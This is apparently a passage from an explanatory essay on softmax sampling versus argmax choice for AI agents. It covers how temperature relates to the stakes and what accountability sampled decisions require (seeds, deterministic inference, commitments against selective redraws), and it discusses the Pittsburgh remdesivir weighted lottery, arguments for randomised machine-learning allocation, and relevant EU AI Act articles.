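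Sparsemax has no such jump. With two replies at β = 0.5, the chance of choosing the worse one falls steadily as the score gap widens, reaching 2.5% at a gap of 1.9 and zero at 2. An agent can therefore combine exclusion with gradual change, but only if the odds between the remaining actions depend on the menu. A quantilizer can be as abrupt as a threshold. If a hundred actions are equally likely under the base distribution and have different scores, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses the tenth-ranked action 10% of the time and never chooses the eleventh, however small the gap between them.

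### Lowering the temperature as the stakes rise

An agent could also sample freely when little depends on the choice and approach argmax when a lot does. If its scores measure what is at stake, softmax does this without adjustment, because higher stakes widen the gaps between scores, which has the same effect as a higher β. The agent needs a separate adjustment only if its scores don't reflect the stakes, for example, if a reward model grades every reply from 0 to 10 whether the question is about a film or a medicine.

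Suppose two replies differ by one point, and the agent wants to lose no more than 10 cents on average by sampling. The agent needs a β of 2.2 if a point is worth €1, and 9.2 if a point is worth €1,000. Raising the stakes a thousandfold requires only about four times the β, because the probability of choosing the worse reply falls exponentially as β increases.

That calculation assumes the agent knows the gap. To keep the same limit for any gap, the agent needs a β of about 2.8 in the low-stakes case and 2,800 in the high-stakes case. The gap with the largest expected loss shrinks as β rises, so the agent has to raise β in proportion to the stakes. At 2,800, it samples only when the scores are within a few thousandths of a point of each other.

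High stakes can also be a reason to lower β. An agent that samples as a hedge against bad scores should use a lower β when it expects larger errors, and a reward model may make its largest errors on rare, serious questions that its training data barely covered. For a question about an unusual drug interaction, the agent would then have reasons both to raise β and to lower it. Changing the temperature doesn't make a doubtful score more reliable, but checking a reference work or asking a pharmacist might. If the agent can do either before it replies, it can score those actions too, and argmax will select one of them whenever the expected benefit outweighs the harm of the delay.

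## Accountability for sampled decisions

Suppose a patient asks an assistant about a medicine and gets reply C, the one the assistant rated worst. The patient complains, and the assistant's operator has to answer for it. If the assistant followed argmax, the operator could at least point out that it always sends the reply it rates highest. If it samples, a critic can make five separate complaints:

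1. The operator can't say why the assistant sent C when it rated A higher.
2. Another patient asked the same question and got A, so the assistant treats like cases differently.
3. Nobody can reproduce the decision in order to check it.
4. Someone could have redrawn until the result suited them.
5. C did harm, and the assistant already rated it worse than A.

Good records can answer some of these complaints. The rest depend on whether the operator had a good reason to sample.

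### Explaining the result of a draw

The only explanation for why the patient got C and not A is that softmax at β = 1 gives C a 9% chance and the random number selected it. Under argmax, the operator could say that the chosen reply had the highest score. This may not tell the patient much, since a reward model's scores can be hard to explain, but it is at least a reason for preferring one reply to another.

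A defender of sampling can reply that the operator is responsible for the policy rather than the draw. This reply has some force, because an operator that gives every patient a 9% chance of C takes the same risk with all of them and deserves the same criticism whether or not C comes up. The principle also prevents people from using chance as an excuse, since someone who breaks a rule whenever a hundred-sided die lands on 1 has chosen to break it in about one case in a hundred.

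But the operator still has to defend the policy. By the averaging argument, the scores alone can't justify giving C a chance of being chosen, so the operator needs another reason.

Even after the draw selects C, the assistant can still send A. A hospital that allocates a scarce drug by lottery has a reason to honour a result it dislikes, because staff who could overrule the draw could favour their friends. The assistant's operator usually has no such reason, so the operator is responsible for letting the assistant send C as well as for choosing the policy.

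### Treating like cases differently

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under announced rules that apply in the same way to everyone. A sampling policy can meet this standard because two patients who ask the same question face the same probabilities, even if one gets A and the other gets C.

Whether equal probabilities are enough to make a decision fair depends on whether what it allocates is scarce. If two patients with equal needs compete for one dose, an equal draw avoids inventing a difference between them. Replies aren't scarce, so the assistant could have sent reply A to both patients, and the one who got C can fairly object that the difference was avoidable.

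Some decisions shouldn't involve comparing people. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, recommend lotteries for many scarce goods but exclude criminal justice. They think randomising verdicts would be unfair because a court has to judge each defendant separately and try to find out whether the accusation is true.

Human decisions vary too. Judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and even with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. Jain and colleagues don't accept this variation as a substitute for a deliberate lottery, because social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. A deliberate lottery at least lets critics examine the probabilities.

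### Repeating a decision

A computer usually draws random numbers by applying a fixed calculation to a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so an operator that saves the seed can repeat the draw.

To choose among the three replies at β = 1, the assistant could divide the range from 0 to 1 into shares. A gets the numbers up to 0.665, B gets those from there to 0.910, and C gets the rest. If the draw produces 0.95, the assistant sends C. A reviewer can check this step with a calculator if the log contains the menu, the scores, β, the seed and the reply. The reviewer would still need to rerun the model to confirm that it produced those scores.

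LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that accepts a seed with each request so that a user can get the same sampled text again.

Argmax doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a large language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). The model should have written the same text every time, but it produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

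The variation came from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding has discarded the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The text that one user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

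Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time a smaller model took to produce 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

Sampling needs the same fix, because rounding differences slightly move the boundaries between the tokens' shares. If the random number falls close to a boundary, a saved seed could still lead to a different token. Once an operator has fixed the rounding problem, the only other thing it needs to repeat a sampled choice is the seed.

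### Preventing selective redraws

A repeatable draw may still be dishonest. Kroll and colleagues point out that any outcome a random process can produce is consistent with its design. If a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, a single tails doesn't prove that the decision-maker cheated.

Softmax is the worst case for this problem because it gives every action some chance. An operator who wants to send C at β = 1 needs about 11 draws on average, and 50 draws are enough 99% of the time. At β = 5, C comes up only about once in 22,000 draws, but a computer would still find a suitable seed almost at once. Kroll and colleagues note that a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few results an hour, whereas a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes.

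A critic with many records can detect cheating more reliably than a critic with one. If C should come up 9% of the time, the chance of seeing it 20 or more times in 100 fair draws is less than one in a thousand. But this test would miss an operator who cheated in a single case. It also relies on accurate records, and Kroll and colleagues warn that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite.

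Cryptography offers a stronger check, called a commitment. It works like a sealed envelope. The operator publishes a code computed from a secret number. The code doesn't reveal the number, but the operator can't later claim to have chosen a different one. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) explains how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, could use one to select people for searches:

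1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, S, and add it to R. The total is the key for the day.
3. When a traveller arrives, a published formula combines the key with the traveller's name and gives the answer "search" or "don't search".
4. At the end of the day, the TSA reveals R, and anyone can check the commitment and recalculate the answers.

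Travellers can't predict the answers because they don't know R. Officials can't choose R to target someone, because they have to commit to it before the dice land. The formula also gives the same answer however often they run it, so redrawing is pointless.

An operator of the assistant would have to commit to β, the scores and the menu, as well as the random number. Suppose the draw produces 0.95. This selects C at β = 1, B at β = 2 and A at β = 5. An operator who could adjust β after seeing the number could therefore send any of the three replies and produce a calculation to match. The operator could also change the result by changing the scores or the menu.

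Kroll and colleagues list conditions that rule out such tricks. The operator must apply the same rule to every decision and record the rule before it knows whom the decisions will affect. A reviewer must be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and its inputs, and no interested party may control the random inputs. All but the last condition also apply to an argmax system, because its operator could alter the scores. Kroll and colleagues say explicitly that showing that a decision followed a rule does not show that the rule is justified.

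### Rare draws over many decisions

At β = 5, the chance of sending C is about 4.5 in 100,000 per message. Over N independent draws, the chance of sending it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000045)^N, which is about 36% for 10,000 messages. The table gives the chance for other values of β and other numbers of messages.

| Messages | β = 5 | β = 7 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
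| 10,000 | 36% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 56% | 0.2% |

Raising β lowers the risk quickly but also removes most of the variety. At β = 10, the assistant sends B only about once in 22,000 messages. An operator that wants to sample between A and B but never send C should exclude C before the draw.

Over 10,000 messages at β = 5, the expected shortfall is about 68 points. Nearly all of it comes from B, and C contributes less than one point. That is a fair measure if C really is only two points worse than A. If C could seriously injure the patient, its score should be much lower. With a score of −10, the chance of sampling C at β = 5 would be less than one in 10²⁵. The danger is greatest when the scale has a floor, as when a reward model grades replies from 0 to 10 and gives 0 to both useless and dangerous replies.

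This is also relevant to the complaint that the assistant already rated C worse. An argmax agent with faulty scores may do more harm, because it can send the same bad reply every time, but it does so by mistake. An operator who samples could have calculated the figures in the table before sending the first message. The harm was therefore foreseeable, and the operator has to say what benefit made the risk acceptable. If the purpose was to learn which replies work, the patient who got C was harmed for the benefit of later patients.

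### The Pittsburgh remdesivir lottery

In the spring of 2020, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital system, didn't have enough of the antiviral drug remdesivir for all its eligible COVID-19 patients, so it allocated the drug by a weighted lottery. White, McCreary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a weighted lottery for scarce treatments in clinical medicine (*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, 2022).

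The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) sets out the rules. Staff first calculated a baseline chance by dividing the number of available courses by the number of patients they expected to be eligible. With 25 courses for 100 patients, the baseline chance was 25%. They then adjusted it for each patient.

| Patient | Baseline multiplied by | Chance if the baseline is 25% |
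|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 25% |
| Lives in a disadvantaged area, or is an essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Both of these | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die within a year from another condition | 0.5 | 13% |
| Likely to die within a year, and has one of the two increases | 0.75 | 19% |

The policy justifies each adjustment separately. COVID-19 had hit poor areas hardest, and the Pennsylvania Department of Health described somewhat higher chances for their residents as one way to reduce the inequality. Essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery clerks as well as nurses, helped keep society running and took risks on its behalf. Patients close to death from another condition had less to gain, but the policy didn't exclude them. UPMC later also halved the chances of patients on ventilators, when evidence emerged that they were less likely to benefit. These reasons explain the direction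 of each adjustment but don't justify its size, such as 25% rather than 10% or 40%.

Each day, a central team identified new eligible patients from all 21 hospitals in the lottery and drew a number from 1 to 100 for each. White and colleagues give the example of a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged area. The baseline chance was 50% at the time, so his was 75%, and he would get the drug if his number was 75 or lower. His number was 11, so he got it.

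Several parts of the procedure address the complaints about sampling. The policy separates the team that allocates the drug from the doctors who treat the patients, and it keeps patients' names, ages and races from the team. It requires two people to witness each draw and record the number and the patient's threshold. Each patient enters only once, so a doctor can't keep resubmitting someone who lost. A patient can appeal if the team got a fact wrong, such as whether they live in a disadvantaged area, but can't appeal the rules. The draw is less secure than one with a commitment, because the policy suggests an ordinary online random number generator and outsiders have to trust the witnesses.

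Staff also had prepared explanations. VitalTalk's *Remdesivir scarce resource FAQ and Delivering Serious News* (2020) told patients that there wasn't enough of the drug, that a lottery was the fairest way to decide, and which circumstances raised or lowered a person's chances. *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024) suggests telling someone who asks about their grandmother that the lottery did not select her and that staff will continue her other treatments. A doctor told the New York Times, in *Who Gets the Covid 19 Vaccine First*, that patients accepted the results even when they lost. He speculated that this was because the hospital was open about its reasons.

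White and colleagues report that 93 patients were eligible for 55 available courses over 24 days of shortage. Staff followed the procedure every day it was required and allocated all the courses. The weights raised essential workers' average chances of receiving the drug from 47% to 60%, and those of patients from disadvantaged areas from 48% to 57%. Black and White patients received the drug at similar rates, 61% and 59%. With so few patients, the weights' effects on who actually got the drug weren't statistically significant.

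The adjusted chances added up to more than the supply because the increases affected more people than the reductions did. If, as in Pittsburgh, 45 patients in 100 live in disadvantaged areas, 20 are essential workers and 9 are close to death, a baseline of 25% allocates about 28 courses on average when only 25 exist. UPMC also set the baseline slightly high to avoid leaving any of the drug unused, and adjusted it each week. Its supply ran out for the last three days of the shortage, so anyone who became eligible then would have had no chance of getting the drug, although the lottery was meant to give everyone a chance.

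In the winter of 2021–22, UPMC used another weighted lottery to allocate 450 doses of an antibody drug. According to McCreary's slides, it restricted the draw to the 10,834 patients at highest risk and doubled the odds for people from disadvantaged areas. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, found that the weighting directed more of the drug to Black patients than an unweighted draw would have. But among patients who won a dose, Black patients were less likely to receive it, a disparity that a fair draw can't correct. They also note that first come, first served, the usual alternative, has little accountability.

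### The case for randomising machine-learning allocations

Jain and colleagues want similar lotteries in other areas where organisations use machine learning to allocate scarce goods, such as job interviews and places on training programmes. They base their argument on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which people can have claims of varying strength to a good, grounded for example in need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. Broome thinks it would be strange if fairness required equal chances for equal claims but no chance for a slightly weaker claim. He therefore favours a lottery in which stronger claims get better chances. The chance is a "surrogate satisfaction" for people who don't get the good.

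Their basic procedure is Luce's rule, with each person weighted by the strength of their claim. The organisation draws one person, removes them from the list, and repeats until every place is filled.

Another argument for sampling is that it makes the same people less likely to lose every time. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies by revenue use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interviews, compared with about 24% if each employer holds its own lottery in which every applicant has an equal chance. The draws have to be separate, because if the supplier gave each applicant one lottery number for all five employers, 75% would again get no interviews.

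The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to two patients who need a kidney. One would have a 99% chance of surviving with it, and the other a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred.

Hooker's case can be compared with one that favours Broome, in which the chances of survival are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the stronger claim gives an average survival chance of 0.51, while the lottery gives 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002. In Hooker's case, the figures are 0.99 and 0.9802. The lottery lowers the average by 0.0098 in both cases, so this reduction can't explain why the second lottery seems so much worse. The first lottery often results in a trivial mistake, while the second occasionally results in a terrible one, which the stronger claimant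 could hardly accept as fair.

Jain and colleagues respond with partial lotteries. Suppose there are 100 places and 400 applicants. The organisation gives 50 places to the applicants with the strongest claims and holds a weighted lottery for the other 50 among the next 100 applicants. In their simulations, partial lotteries reduced the expected benefit by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation with more than two organisations, the share of people rejected by every organisation fell by over 20% when the organisations accepted a loss of about 2%. But a partial lottery gives no chance to the person just below its lower limit, so it overrides some claims that are only slightly weaker than those it includes.

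Their other main argument is that the scores are uncertain. Using Swiss data on unemployment, they trained models to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year, then selected the highest-risk quarter of people to receive help. In one experiment, they trained each model 11 times on different samples of the data. People got help automatically if all 11 versions placed them in the top quarter. If only some versions did, they entered a lottery, with their chances weighted by the number of versions that placed them there.

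Jain and colleagues suggest that an organisation may lose nothing by randomising, because its predictions are uncertain anyway. But their results show a small loss, consistent with the averaging argument. Choosing the highest predictions was right between 62.9% and 64.3% of the time, depending on the type of model, and the lottery lowered this by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The case for the lottery therefore depends on the claims of the people who would otherwise have no chance, and the assistant's three replies have no such claims.

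### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't prohibit sampling. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, access to public benefits and emergency patient triage. Three of its provisions are relevant to the complaints above.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. The Act doesn't mention random seeds. But an operator that omits the seed or the drawn number from its log can't show that a sampled decision followed its rule.

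Article 15 requires a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects. The natural reading is that accuracy mustn't deteriorate or fluctuate badly, which doesn't require a system to give identical answers to identical questions. A sampling system could comply if its error rate, including errors from drawing worse actions, stays acceptable.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. The right applies to most kinds of high-risk system the Act lists. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a lottery, that would presumably include the fact that chance played a part, the probabilities the person faced and the reasons for the weights.

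The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
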